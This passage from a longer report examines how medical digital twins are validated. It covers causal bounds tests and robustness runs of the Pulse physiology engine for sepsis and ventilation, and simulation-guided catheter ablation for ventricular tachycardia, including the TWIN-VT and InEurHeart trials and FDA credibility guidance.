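Cornish and colleagues describe a patient by a starting state, X₀, followed by a sequence of actions, a₁ to a_T, with a new observation after each. The starting state might be the patient's age, weight and blood pressure on admission, and the actions might be the drug doses given each hour. A twin is interventionally correct if the following holds for essentially every starting state x₀ and every possible sequence of actions:

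distribution of the twin's outputs, given x₀ and a₁ … a_T = distribution of real outcomes if someone imposed a₁ … a_T on patients who start at x₀

The definition requires a twin to reproduce the distribution of outcomes. If 30% of patients with a certain starting state would die under a treatment, a correct twin produces death in 30% of its runs, but it need not identify which patients would die. This is enough to compare treatments, including plans in which the doctor adjusts each dose to the response so far. The definition is still demanding because it covers sequences of treatment that doctors rarely or never use.

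It also describes predictions made at the outset, whereas many twins update as measurements arrive. Cornish and colleagues show that an updating twin is correct if its first predictions are interventionally correct and its later ones are consistent with them. Developers can check consistency by simulation alone, so only the first predictions need evidence from patients. However, even a correct twin can mispredict what comes next if it starts advising midway through a patient's treatment. This can happen when the doctors who chose the earlier doses had information that the twin lacks, because their choices then carry information about the patient.

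### Why matching the records is not enough

Cornish and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads quickly but sends a car with old pads into a skid. The drivers know roughly how old their pads are, so those with old pads avoid braking hard. The dataset does not record the age of the pads.

Suppose that half the cars have new pads and stop in 30 m under hard braking, while the other half need 50 m. Every hard stop in the dataset comes from a car with new pads, so a twin that predicts 30 m matches the data perfectly, and one that predicts an average of 40 m appears to be wrong by 10 m. But 40 m is the correct average for an automated system that would brake hard in every car.

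The age of the brake pads is an unmeasured confounder in the fleet's data, as severity of illness is when treatment records omit it. Recording more variables helps, but it rarely rules out confounding. Even if the fleet's data included the age of the brake pads, the weather could still be a confounder.

Even with an unlimited number of patient records, no analysis can certify a twin as interventionally correct without a further assumption. The records do not show what would have happened to untreated patients if they had received a given treatment. An analyst could suppose that all of them would have recovered, or that all of them would have died. Both suppositions agree with every entry in the dataset, but they imply different average outcomes under the treatment, so a twin cannot be correct under both. Each additional untreated patient adds another unknown outcome. Statisticians call this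 the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it arises whenever some patients did not receive the treatment being studied.

A randomised trial removes confounding by letting chance choose the treatment, and researchers have run such trials for some heart models. Confounding also disappears if the recorded state and the action fully determine the next state. That assumption may be reasonable for some low-level physics, but not for patients. Otherwise, developers have to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which Cornish and colleagues think is rarely true of typical datasets.

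The same records can still prove a twin wrong, because an interventionally correct twin must satisfy some conditions that involve only quantities that can be estimated from the records. If one of those conditions fails, the twin is incorrect, regardless of what the doctors knew. Passing does not certify the twin, because it may still be wrong about what the records leave out.

### Bounds that hold whatever the doctors knew

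The condition that Cornish and colleagues test comes from a result that the econometrician Charles Manski published in 1990. Take an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that 60% of comparable patients received a certain sequence of treatments and that their mean outcome was 0.7. Nobody knows how the other 40% would have fared under that sequence, but each of their outcomes would have been between 0 and 1. The mean if everyone had received the sequence is therefore somewhere between these two values:

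Lowest possible mean: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42

Highest possible mean: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82

A twin that predicts a mean of 0.9 is wrong whatever the hidden factors are, while one that predicts 0.5 may be right. A direct comparison with the records would rate the two predictions as equally good, because both differ from the observed mean by 0.2. A prediction of exactly 0.7, the observed mean, would not be ruled out, but the data would not confirm it either.

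The distance between the bounds equals the share of patients who did not receive the treatment, multiplied by the range of the outcome. If 95% had received it and their mean outcome were the same, the bounds would be 0.665 and 0.715. If only 5% had, the bounds would be 0.035 and 0.985, and almost any prediction would pass the test.

This is a serious problem for treatment given over several hours. With 25 possible treatments each hour, there are 390,625 possible sequences over four hours, and few patients follow any particular one. Cornish and colleagues narrow the bounds by looking at patients whose condition along the way makes the next treatment a common choice. But this introduces a new difficulty, because nobody knows how a patient's condition would have developed under a treatment the patient did not receive.

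Suppose the question is about treatment A followed by treatment B, for patients whose blood pressure would be low after an hour of A. Of 1,000 patients, 900 received A in the first hour. Of the 900, 300 had low pressure after A, and 270 of those 300 then received B. Another 60 of the 900 received B after A without having low pressure. The 100 patients outside this group started with something other than A, so we don't know what their pressure would have been after A.

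| Bounds | Patients counted | Of these, received A then B | Width of the bounds, as a share of the outcome's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski's, for all patients | 1,000 | 330 | 67% |
| Cornish and colleagues', for those with low pressure after A | 400 | 270 | 32.5% |

The 400 patients are the 300 with low pressure and all 100 who never received A. Some of those 100 might not have had low pressure if they had received A, and so would not belong in the group. Including them all is cautious because it makes the share of unknown outcomes as large as possible. If the mean outcome of the 270 was 0.7, the bounds are about 0.47 and 0.80.

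Cornish and colleagues prove that tightening these bounds requires further assumptions. They also show that the method needs groups defined by ranges, because for continuous measurements it cannot in general give useful bounds for patients whose blood pressure would take one exact value. A rejection therefore shows that the twin is wrong on average for a group, but not which individual predictions are wrong.

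Real samples are finite, so the researchers add a margin of error to the bound and another to the twin's mean, and reject the twin only if the two margins do not overlap. They calculate the margins from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size but produces wide margins. With 400 patients and 400 simulated runs, each margin in the first example would be about 0.07 at the usual 5% level, and even the twin that predicts 0.9 would not be rejected. Rejecting it would take about 1,150 patients and 1,150 runs. The Pulse study tested so many hypotheses that rejecting this twin at the study's strictest threshold would take about 3,400 of each.

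### The test of Pulse

The patient data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. Cornish and colleagues extracted 11,677 sepsis trajectories, each covering the first four hours in intensive care. They considered two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They divided the hourly dose of each into five levels, giving 25 possible dose combinations each hour.

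The researchers used 5% of the trajectories to choose hypotheses and the other 11,094 to test them, so that no hypothesis was tested on the patients used to choose it. For each hour, they grouped patients by sex, by age quartile and by whether the quantity under test was above or below its median. They kept each combination of hour, treatment sequence and patient group that occurred at least once in the 5% sample. This gave 721 combinations, each with two hypotheses, that Pulse's mean is not too low and that it is not too high, for a total of 1,442. They then ran 26,115 simulations, each starting from a real patient's data and using the median dose for each dose level.

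The researchers rejected 85 hypotheses while limiting the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. They rejected 281 when they instead calculated the margins by bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Bootstrapping gives narrower margins but is only approximately valid.

| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Rejected (Hoeffding) | Rejected (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 | 47 |
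| Sodium | 94 | 21 | 46 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 | 33 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 | 43 |
| Calcium | 88 | 5 | 44 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 | 19 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure | 70 | 3 | 13 |
| Bicarbonate | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 | 8 |
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 78 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean blood pressure | 92 | 0 | 3 |
| Respiration rate | 172 | 0 | 12 |
| Heart rate | 162 | 0 | 1 |
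| Diastolic blood pressure | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Arterial pH | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Two totals in the paper do not match its tables. The text reports rejections for ten quantities, but the full appendix table shows rejections for only nine. The tenth may be arterial oxygen pressure, which has one rejection under Manski's original bounds and none under the new ones. The hypotheses in the appendix table add up to 1,522, not the stated 1,442. The difference is the 80 hypotheses about arterial pH, which is not among the 14 quantities that the researchers set out to test. Neither discrepancy changes which outputs failed.

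The new bounds were more useful than Manski's original ones. The researchers rejected about 6% of the hypotheses with the new bounds, but only 22 of 690, or about 3%, when they repeated the analysis with Manski's.

Where Pulse failed, its errors were also consistent in direction, with chloride and skin temperature too low and sodium and glucose too high. A developer can look for the cause in the relevant part of the model, and a user can treat those outputs with caution.

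It is less clear that Pulse mispredicted the effect of treatment. The version the researchers used let them set only seven starting values for a patient: age, sex, weight, heart rate, respiration rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Everything else started at a default, including eight of the nine rejected quantities, which account for 83 of the 85 rejections. Pulse may therefore have been wrong about a patient's chloride before the simulated treatment began. It fails the definition of interventional correctness either way, since a correct twin has to reproduce the range of chloride levels found in real patients with the same starting data. But the rejections alone are not enough to tell whether the error lies in the starting values, which would call for more measurements on admission, or in the simulated response to fluids, which would call for a better model of physiology.

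An output can be inaccurate even when no hypothesis about it is rejected. The stricter method rejected none of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate, but Pulse could still predict heart rate badly within the bounds.

### When the closer match is the wrong one

Cornish and colleagues also compared Pulse with the records directly, as a developer who ignored confounding might. For two combinations of patient group and treatment sequence, they plotted Pulse's mean bicarbonate level over four hours beside the mean for the real patients who had received the same treatments.

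Pulse's prediction was close to the records in one plot and further away in the other. The closer prediction was refuted by the bounds in the first hour, because Pulse's mean was above the highest value consistent with the data. The other prediction was not refuted at any hour, so it could be right, although the data do not establish that it is. A naive assessment based on closeness to the records would therefore have preferred the prediction that was refuted.

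This can happen because the tolerance depends on how many patients followed the treatment. If 95% did and their mean was 0.7, a prediction of 0.75 is wrong, since the upper bound is 0.715. If only 60% did, with the same mean, a prediction of 0.5 can still be right. The same pattern appeared for glucose. In two cases, the histograms of simulated and real values looked almost equally similar, but the test rejected only one of them.

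### Limits of the test

The method assumes that the modelled process stays the same between testing and later use. MIMIC-III covers patients treated at one hospital more than a decade ago, and sepsis care may have changed since. If patients now respond differently to the same actions, for instance because they arrive earlier in their illness, a twin that was correct for the earlier patients may no longer be correct. Using a twin can add to the shift, because its predictions change the treatment that patients receive. Bounds that protect against confounding do not protect against these changes.

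The bounds are wide because the method assumes so little. Some rejections occurred even when only about 30% of patients had followed the treatment, but the test will often miss moderate errors. The researchers also limited each outcome to the range between its 20th and 80th percentiles in the held-out sample, replacing values outside that range with the nearest limit. This keeps the bounds narrow enough to be useful, and moderate changes to the range made little difference to the number of rejections. However, it makes the test largely insensitive to extremes, which are the values most likely to matter in intensive care. The test also compares only means, so a twin with the right average but the wrong spread could pass, although the same method could test other features of the distribution.

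Cornish and colleagues describe their choice of subgroups as ad hoc. Dividing patients by sex, age and a median is convenient, but averaging over such broad groups could hide a serious failure that affects only patients with kidney disease. They suggest that machine learning could search for subgroups in which a twin fails. They also left out patients with any missing hourly vital signs, so the results apply to patients whom staff monitored closely.

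Analysts can narrow the bounds by assuming that hidden factors have only a limited influence on doctors' choices. In a sensitivity analysis, they calculate how the conclusion changes as the assumed limit increases. They cannot verify the limit from the records, as Taufiq (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*.

Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, considers twins that combine a mechanistic model with learned components. Cao divides the predicted outcome of a treatment strategy into a part that the data support, because enough similar patients followed the strategy, and a part that depends on the mechanistic model. Twins that fit the data equally well can still give different answers about a treatment. A statistical correction removes this difference for the supported part, but it needs an accurate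 model of how doctors choose treatments. For the unsupported part, Cao assumes that the mechanistic model is wrong by at most some amount ε and works out which outcomes remain possible. If more patients later follow the strategy, their results can show that ε is larger than the developers assumed. The method can give a doctor a narrower answer than Cornish and colleagues' bounds, but it seems to assume that the records include the reasons for doctors' choices, which Cornish and colleagues set out to avoid assuming.

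### Running the engine across its whole range

The sepsis study treats Pulse as a closed box and compares its outputs with patient data. It does not test whether the software runs reliably for all the inputs a user could enter. Nanini and colleagues published a study of that question in October 2026. Pulse's maintainers had acknowledged that they had never done a formal sensitivity analysis.

Nanini and colleagues simulated patients on a ventilator. They varied seven inputs: heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, respiration rate, the volume of each breath, the oxygen fraction and the pressure that the ventilator maintains between breaths. They ran the same 160 combinations on one male and one female body, each with healthy lungs and with three severities of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure, for a total of 1,280 runs. Software checked each run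 for four kinds of problem, and a run could have more than one.

| Flag | Runs |
|---|---|
| Pulse refused an input | 0 |
| The solver failed and produced no usable output | 20 |
| An average output was physiologically implausible | 126 |
| The outputs did not settle to a steady state | 530 |
| No flag | 663 (51.8%) |

The last figure excludes runs that merely failed to settle. If those are included, 1,134 of the 1,280 runs remain, or 88.6%, so the figure does not mean that almost half the runs failed. The healthy female body had the fewest clean runs, 42 of 160, and the male body with moderate ARDS had the most, 144. Healthy lungs did badly partly because their oxygen saturation reached its natural ceiling, which the software counted as a suspicious flat line.

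Runs most often failed to settle because the volume of each breath kept changing. This resembles a real problem in which a patient's own efforts to breathe conflict with the ventilator. In 64 affected cases, Nanini and colleagues replaced Pulse's model of the patient's effort with a fixed pressure threshold for triggering a breath. The typical variation in breath volume fell from 35% of the mean to under 2%. They recommend the fixed threshold only for generating data, since it can miss a real patient's weak efforts. If the unstable runs are filtered out, a machine-learning model trained on the rest will have fewer examples of a problem that could occur in hospital.

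Other runs were too short. With pure oxygen, the oxygen pressure in the blood was still rising when the two-minute recording ended. Nanini and colleagues extended 44 runs with healthy lungs to five minutes, and 40 settled, at a median of 643 mmHg, close to what a standard equation predicts. But a check for stability alone would have accepted three of those 40 that settled above 1,400 mmHg, which is impossible at sea level, where the total pressure of the air is 760 mmHg.

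All 20 solver failures occurred on the male body, while Pulse was still preparing the patient and before the ventilator started. They came from only eight combinations of inputs, each at the edge of the permitted range. Pulse calculates blood volume from weight alone, so the heavier male body had more blood. When the researchers lowered its blood volume from 4,803 mL to 4,400 mL, none of the 20 runs failed, although eight still had other flags. In a separate set of runs with mid-range inputs, both bodies failed within a narrow band of lung severity, between 0.879 and 0.946 on Pulse's scale from 0 to 1, so the result does not mean that Pulse is generally less stable for men. A developer who trained a model on the remaining runs could still introduce a false difference between the sexes, because the 20 failures removed only male patients from the data.

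These checks are closer to verification than to validation, and Nanini and colleagues say that they did not compare Pulse with patient data. A run can pass all four checks and still be wrong about every real patient. The sepsis study varied only fluids and vasopressors, so it could not have found the solver failures or the slow rise in oxygen. The two studies also examine mostly different outputs. Of the 85 rejections in the sepsis study, 80 concern quantities that Nanini and colleagues did not assess, such as chloride and skin temperature. Neither study explains how Pulse's inputs affect those quantities, so the source of the largest known errors remains unexamined.

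The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Nanini and colleagues tested version 4.3.1 and warn that their results may not apply to version 4.4.0. The maintainers released that version on 30 September 2026, just before the study appeared, with revised models of the lungs, heart and nervous system. The rejections in the sepsis study come from an earlier release and would also need rechecking on the new version.

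### Matching the evidence to the claim

Pulse's documentation describes it as "not necessarily for high fidelity predictive purposes". Wrong chloride levels may do little harm if an instructor uses Pulse to teach students how a ventilator works, but they could do a great deal of harm if a hospital used it to choose fluids for a patient with sepsis.

Vallée (2026), in *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins*, turns the principle that validation should match the claim into a list of requirements.

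| Claim | What the twin does | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Represents a patient's current state | Reliable measurements, usability tests, checks for missing data |
| Predictive | Forecasts an outcome | Calibration, and tests on other hospitals and later periods |
| Counterfactual | Compares possible treatments | A precise causal question, control of confounding, sensitivity analysis |
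| Interventional | Recommends or changes treatment | Prospective evaluation, safety monitoring, evidence of benefit from a randomised or similar study |
| Population health | Guides screening or resources | Calibration for the population, tests of fairness, monitoring after introduction |

Vallée applies the scheme to a published twin that plans radiotherapy for an aggressive brain tumour. The twin combines a model of tumour growth with each patient's scans and searches for a better dose schedule. In a simulated group of 100 patients, its schedules delayed the tumour's progression by a median of about six days for the same total dose, or achieved similar control with 16.7% less radiation. The developers represented uncertainty carefully but did not compare the predicted course of the tumours with outcomes in an independent group of patients. Because the twin recommends treatment, Vallée concludes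 that it would also need causal analysis and a prospective clinical evaluation before guiding care. The six-day gain was calculated using the model itself, so an error in the growth equations would affect both the recommended schedule and the estimate of its benefit.

For counterfactual claims, Vallée recommends target trial emulation. Researchers write down the randomised trial that would answer their question, including who is eligible, when follow-up starts and which treatments they compare, and then imitate it as closely as existing records allow. This prevents many mistakes, such as starting follow-up at different points for treated and untreated patients, but it does not remove unmeasured confounding. The emulated trial can therefore support a twin only as far as the emulation's assumptions hold. The bounds of Cornish and colleagues could serve as a check that does not depend on those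 assumptions.

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes using a digital twin to simulate each person's outcome both with and without treatment, instead of inferring the unobserved outcome from other people. The paper anticipates the objection that this amounts to the old statistical modelling idea of trusting a simulation because it predicts well. The objection has merit because only one of the two simulated outcomes can be checked against what happened to the person, and accurate predictions of that outcome cannot by themselves validate the other.

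Vallée also proposes, in the article on clinical decision support, that every medical twin come with a validation statement listing its target population, its prediction horizon, the treatments it can compare, the uncertainty of its outputs and the conditions in which it is known to fail. The two studies could be used to fill in part of this statement for the versions of Pulse that they tested. The statement could warn users about chloride and sodium in the first hours of sepsis, and about the band of lung severity in which the solver fails. The entry for treatments that Pulse can compare in patients with sepsis would have to stay empty, because neither study provides the evidence to fill it in.

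## Heart models that guide catheter ablation

Hospital records could not show whether Pulse predicts the effect of a treatment on patients with sepsis. Cardiologists can test a model of the heart's electrical activity more directly. If the model predicts that burning a certain spot will stop an abnormal rhythm, they can burn the spot and see within seconds whether the rhythm stops.

Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, that can prevent them from pumping blood. It often comes from scar tissue left by a heart attack. Dense scar does not conduct electricity, but strands of surviving muscle within it can conduct slowly. An electrical wave may enter one of these strands, emerge on the far side after the muscle there has recovered from the last beat, and travel back around to the entrance. Cardiologists call the narrow strand that sustains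 this circuit the isthmus.

In catheter ablation, a cardiologist threads a thin tube through a blood vessel into the heart and burns the isthmus. To find it, the cardiologist normally provokes the arrhythmia and records signals inside the heart while it lasts, but many patients' blood pressure falls too far for this. epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026) reports a recurrence rate of about 40% after standard ablation. Drugs are the main alternative. *Is ablation better than antiarrhythmic drugs for ventricular tachycardia?* (Padilla, 2026) describes a trial substudy in which ablation worked better than sotalol and about as well as amiodarone, which has a higher risk of side effects.

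### From a scan to a target

Engineers in Natalia Trayanova's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University build models of patients' ventricles from MRI scans, using the steps described in *Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025). Before the scan, the patient receives a contrast agent that lingers in scar and makes it look bright. An operator marks points on the inner and outer surfaces of the heart wall, and software fills in the rest of the boundary. The software then classifies tissue above 50% of the maximum brightness as dense scar, tissue between 35% and 50% as border zone, and anything darker as healthy muscle.

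The engineers next divide the wall into a mesh of about four million points, roughly 0.4 mm apart, and set the direction of the muscle fibres by rule. Across the mesh, they solve an equation of this form:

∂V/∂t = ∇·(D∇V) − I/C

V is the voltage across the cell membrane. The first term on the right describes how voltage spreads from neighbouring tissue, and D is larger where the tissue conducts well. I is the current through the membrane's ion channels, calculated using a published model of human heart cells, and C is the membrane's capacitance. In the border zone, the engineers reduce conduction and lengthen the time each cell stays active. They treat dense scar as electrically inactive.

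They then try to provoke VT in the model, much as a cardiologist would in the patient. They pace it from seven sites in turn, with six regular beats followed by up to three early ones, and count a circuit as VT if the wave goes round at least twice. The wave can keep going only if the muscle ahead of it has recovered. If a loop is 10 cm long and the muscle needs 300 ms to recover, a wave travelling at 0.6 m/s returns after 167 ms and dies out, but one travelling at 0.3 m/s returns after 333 ms and can continue. The brightness thresholds therefore matter a great deal, because they determine which tissue conducts slowly in the model.

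An investigator finds the isthmus of the simulated circuit and marks the smallest burn that would interrupt it. The engineers make that tissue inert in the model and pace it again, because a burn can create a path for a new circuit. They repeat this until pacing no longer starts VT, then export the burns as targets to the cardiologist's navigation system.

Waight and colleagues describe no machine learning in these steps. The thresholds are fixed, the equations are physical, and a person picks the target by eye. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is subjective and report that researchers are exploring machine learning to automate it. The model also takes in patient data only once, so it lacks the continuing updates that most definitions of a digital twin require.

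### Checking the circuit with a catheter

The predicted circuit gives a physical reason for the cardiologist to burn a particular spot, and a catheter can test it. During ventricular tachycardia (VT), a catheter on the isthmus should detect electrical activity midway between beats, when most of the ventricle is quiet, because the wave is then moving slowly through the isthmus.

Entrainment is a stricter check. The cardiologist paces the heart from the catheter slightly faster than the arrhythmia, stops, and times how long the wave takes to return to the catheter:

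return time ≈ one lap of the circuit + travel from the catheter to the circuit and back

If the catheter is on the circuit, the second term is zero. In one of Waight and colleagues' patients, the arrhythmia repeated every 400 ms and the wave returned to the predicted target after 398 ms. From a spot 40 ms from the circuit, the return would have taken about 480 ms, well outside the doctors' 30 ms tolerance. The shape of the electrocardiogram (ECG) should also stay the same during pacing from the isthmus, because the wave still leaves the scar by its usual exit. Finally, the cardiologist can burn the spot and see whether the arrhythmia stops. In another patient, it stopped within five seconds of a burn 4 mm from a predicted target. A feature attribution that highlighted the most influential pixels in the scan would not give the cardiologist a return time to measure.

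In practice, doctors often could not make these checks. They induced 43 arrhythmias in 18 patients and found activity between beats in only 16 of the 43. They attempted entrainment in four of those 16 and found the pattern expected of an isthmus in three, all directly beneath predicted targets. They tried to stop six arrhythmias by burning tissue and succeeded with five, four of them at a predicted target. The models also placed 40 of their 92 circuits on the heart's outer surface, where a catheter inside the ventricle cannot properly test predictions, and the doctors mapped that surface in only five patients.

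### How closely the targets matched

The 2025 study is a fair comparison in one important respect, because the engineers built the models without knowing what the doctors found, and the doctors performed conventional ablation without seeing the models. Of the doctors' 709 burns, 426, or 60.1%, were within 5 mm (about the radius of a typical burn) of a predicted target.

That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many burns would have landed so close by chance. Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Combined Anatomical and Functional Modelling with Purely Anatomical Assessment*, report an average target of 26 mm by 7.5 mm. Adding a 5 mm margin all round roughly triples its area, so a comparison without the margin is more informative. On the 2025 study's averages, the targets covered between a sixth and a fifth of the low-voltage tissue, where the doctors did most of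 their burning, but about 44% of the area they burned lay inside a target. That is clearly more than if the burns had been scattered at random over the damaged tissue.

The twins and the doctors might still agree because both follow the scar. To test what the simulation adds, Waight and colleagues used the same scans to compare the twins with software that only traces channels through the scar. Each method marked about 10 cm² per patient. The twins located 13 of the 16 sites with activity between beats, while the software located eight, all of which the twins also found. The twins also located 21 of the 26 zones of slow conduction, compared with 14 for the software. The paper reports p = 0.02 for the difference on the 16 sites, but an exact version of the same test gives 0.06, based on the five sites that only the twins found. The simulation probably adds something, but the sample is too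 small to be sure.

The twins also marked many places where doctors found nothing. In the 2025 study, Waight and colleagues divided each heart into 17 standard segments, or 306 in all. Their published percentages match these counts:

| | Doctors found a critical site | Doctors found none |
|---|---|---|
| Twin marked a target | 13 | 47 |
| Twin marked no target | 3 | 243 |

Only 13 of the 60 marked segments (21.7%) contained a site that the doctors confirmed. Waight and colleagues suspect that many of the other 47 contain circuits that could occur but that doctors did not provoke, because they pace from fewer sites and have to stop if the patient becomes unstable. They may be right, in which case burning those sites could prevent later recurrences, but the study cannot show which of the unprovoked circuits could actually occur. The twins produced VT in all 18 hearts, including the three in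 which doctors could not induce a sustained, regular VT, so there is no evidence yet that the model can identify a heart without a workable circuit.

The operational domain also doesn't include everyone with VT. The researchers screened another 17 patients but excluded them because their scans were not good enough to build either kind of model. Clean scans are especially hard to get from patients with implanted defibrillators, who make up a large share of people with VT.

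### Ten patients treated from their twins

In the TWIN-VT trial, cardiologists aimed only at the twins' targets instead of looking for their own, according to AP's *To fix a patient's irregular heartbeat, doctors first tested its digital 'twin'*. Chrispin, Prakosa and colleagues reported the results in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited the trial to one hospital and ten patients, and it had no control group. At the end of the procedure, the cardiologists could not provoke VT in any of the patients, and no complications occurred around the time of the procedure.

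Accounts of the longer-term result differ on whether to count patients with early recurrences as successes. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* reports that all ten patients were free of arrhythmia more than a year later, although two had a brief episode while healing. epocrates counts eight of the ten, excluding two whose early recurrences resolved after doctors adjusted their treatment. Eight patients had stopped taking anti-arrhythmic drugs and the other two were on lower doses.

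The choice affects how the trial compares with the 60% long-term success rate that Johns Hopkins gives for traditional ablation. If each patient had a 60% chance of success, all ten would succeed about 0.6% of the time and eight or more would succeed about 17% of the time, so only the first result would be remarkable. The 60% also comes from other patients, and *From recurrence to relevance* (2026), an international survey of physicians, notes that trials of VT ablation are hard to compare because they don't report outcomes in a standard way. Patients with good scans, treated by the hospital that developed the technique, might do better than average whatever method their doctors used.

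The result at the end of the procedure is closer to a test of the model. After the last simulated burn, the model predicts that no VT can start, and the doctors found none in any of the ten hearts. But conventional ablation had the same result in 16 of the 18 patients in the 2025 study. At that rate, ten successes in a row would occur about 30% of the time. Waight and colleagues (2026) also caution that failure to induce VT after ablation is an uncertain predictor of whether it will return.

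Ten patients are enough to show that engineers can build the models for real procedures and that cardiologists can act on them. They might also have revealed a gross failure. They provide little evidence about rare harm, since ten procedures without a complication are compatible with a true complication rate as high as about 26%. Johns Hopkins claims that the procedures were faster and more accurate, but the results can't establish this because there was no comparison group of similar patients treated without a twin.

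Chrispin told AP that cardiologists might also burn less tissue. The 2025 study supports this only weakly. The twins' targets covered an average of 10.9 cm² per patient, while the doctors who had not seen them burned 11.5 cm².

### A randomised trial of a simpler model

InEurHeart has the strongest design of these studies. It included 113 patients with VT after a heart attack, at 14 centres in France, Germany, Switzerland and Austria, according to IHU Liryc (2026), the Bordeaux heart-rhythm institute whose researchers helped run the study. The results appeared in the *European Heart Journal* in February 2026.

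In the guided arm, cardiologists worked from a three-dimensional model of the patient's heart, built from a CT scan with the help of AI. In the other arm, they found their targets by conventional mapping inside the heart. The primary endpoint is procedure length, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia (InEurHeart)*.

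| Outcome | CT-guided | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of procedure | 120 minutes | 149 minutes |
| No recurrence at one year | 77% | 67% |
| Major complications | 1.8% | 3.5% |

The model that IHU Liryc calls a "digital twin" seems to be a detailed map. BiotechHunter's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* describes it as showing anatomy and primary ablation targets, and IHU Liryc adds that it locates the scar. Neither mentions simulation of electrical activity. The trial therefore provides good evidence about planning an ablation from a scan, but almost none about the equations in the Johns Hopkins models.

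The 29-minute saving is the result the trial was designed to measure. The difference in recurrence is less certain. If the two arms were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from roughly −6 to +26 points. A trial would need about 310 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. The complication rates correspond to one patient in one arm and two in the other. IHU Liryc also reports that episodes of arrhythmia fell by 90% in the guided arm, but it gives no matching figure for the conventional arm, where ablation should also have reduced them. InHeart, the company that makes the model, is a spin-off of the institute, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

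Even a conclusive result would apply to the whole procedure, not to the model alone. Cardiologists who have a map of targets can skip some of the mapping inside the heart, so they might finish sooner even if the targets were mediocre. They can correct a poor target by burning a wider area. They can also miss a good target if the model and the heart are misaligned. Waight and colleagues list this alignment, which a person does by hand, among the possible sources of error in their study. To test the model itself, researchers could use the same procedure in two groups, taking the targets from simulation in one and from anatomy alone in the other. Waight and colleagues compared those two sources, but neither guided treatment.

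### Judging one target by the FDA's method

The FDA allowed TWIN-VT under an investigational device exemption, which permits research on a device but does not approve it for sale. In November 2023, the agency published guidance on assessing the credibility of computational models that support an application to market a device. The guidance draws on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

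The developer starts with the question of interest, which is the decision someone has to make. The developer then specifies the context of use, which is what the model contributes to that decision, for which patients and alongside what other evidence. The risk of relying on the model is judged from model influence, which is the weight given to the model compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm a wrong decision could do. The greater this risk, the stronger the verification and validation have to be.

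Suppose a twin marks a target on the septum, the wall between the two ventricles. The table applies these steps to two ways of using the twin. The table is an illustration, not an FDA assessment.

| Step | The doctor checks the target with a catheter first | The doctor burns the target without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Where should the doctor burn this septum to stop the VT? | The same |
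| Context of use | The model suggests where to look, in a patient with a good scan | The model chooses the site, in a patient with a good scan |
| Model influence | Moderate, because measurements can overrule it | High, because little else bears on the choice |
| Consequence of error | The VT continues, or the burn damages healthy muscle | The same |
| Evidence in proportion | True sites usually lie close to a marked target | Each marked target is usually a true site, and patients do at least as well as with mapping |

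The consequences are serious in both columns. One patient in the 2025 study developed a hole in the septum after conventional ablation there, and surgeons had to patch it.

The published evidence is encouraging for the first use. The twins placed a target within 5 mm of 13 of the 16 sites that doctors could identify, although with so few sites the true rate could be from 54% to 96%. A false target would waste some of the doctor's time. In the second use, it would lead to an unnecessary burn, and doctors found no critical site in 47 of the 60 segments that the twins marked. TWIN-VT was nearer to the second use, so a limit of ten patients was a reasonable precaution.

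Developers hope to save time, much of it by skipping mapping inside the heart, but this mapping is also the step that would catch a wrong target. Waight and colleagues (2026) suggest that imaging-based models might one day remove the need for it. As models replace more of this mapping, they have more influence on treatment and so need more evidence to support them.

Some of that evidence would have to come from the model itself. For verification, engineers could refine the mesh and check that the target stays in the same place. For uncertainty quantification, they could vary the boundaries of the scar. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* describes a method that does this. The method simulates circuits in several versions of the same heart, compares the ECG each circuit would produce with the patient's own recording, and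 combines the plausible circuits into a heat map of targets. Its developers had to vary the scar to find the circuit that best matched the recording. A target that appears in every version deserves more confidence than one that disappears when the scar threshold moves by a few per cent.

The FDA's guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms, but not those that consist only of machine learning. If engineers replaced the brightness thresholds with a neural network, they would need to test the network separately on scans from other hospitals and scanners. They would also need to run the simulation on both the network's outline of the scar and an expert's, and measure how far the target moves. Even if the outlines closely agree, a small error at the edge of a strand can open or close a circuit.

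## Explaining predictions of aircraft cracks and engine wear

Aircraft engineers wait much longer than cardiologists to learn whether a model's prediction was right. A fatigue crack grows a little each time the load on the metal changes, and it can take thousands of flight hours to become dangerous. Engineers have to set an inspection date in the meantime, so it matters whether the prediction comes with an explanation they can check.

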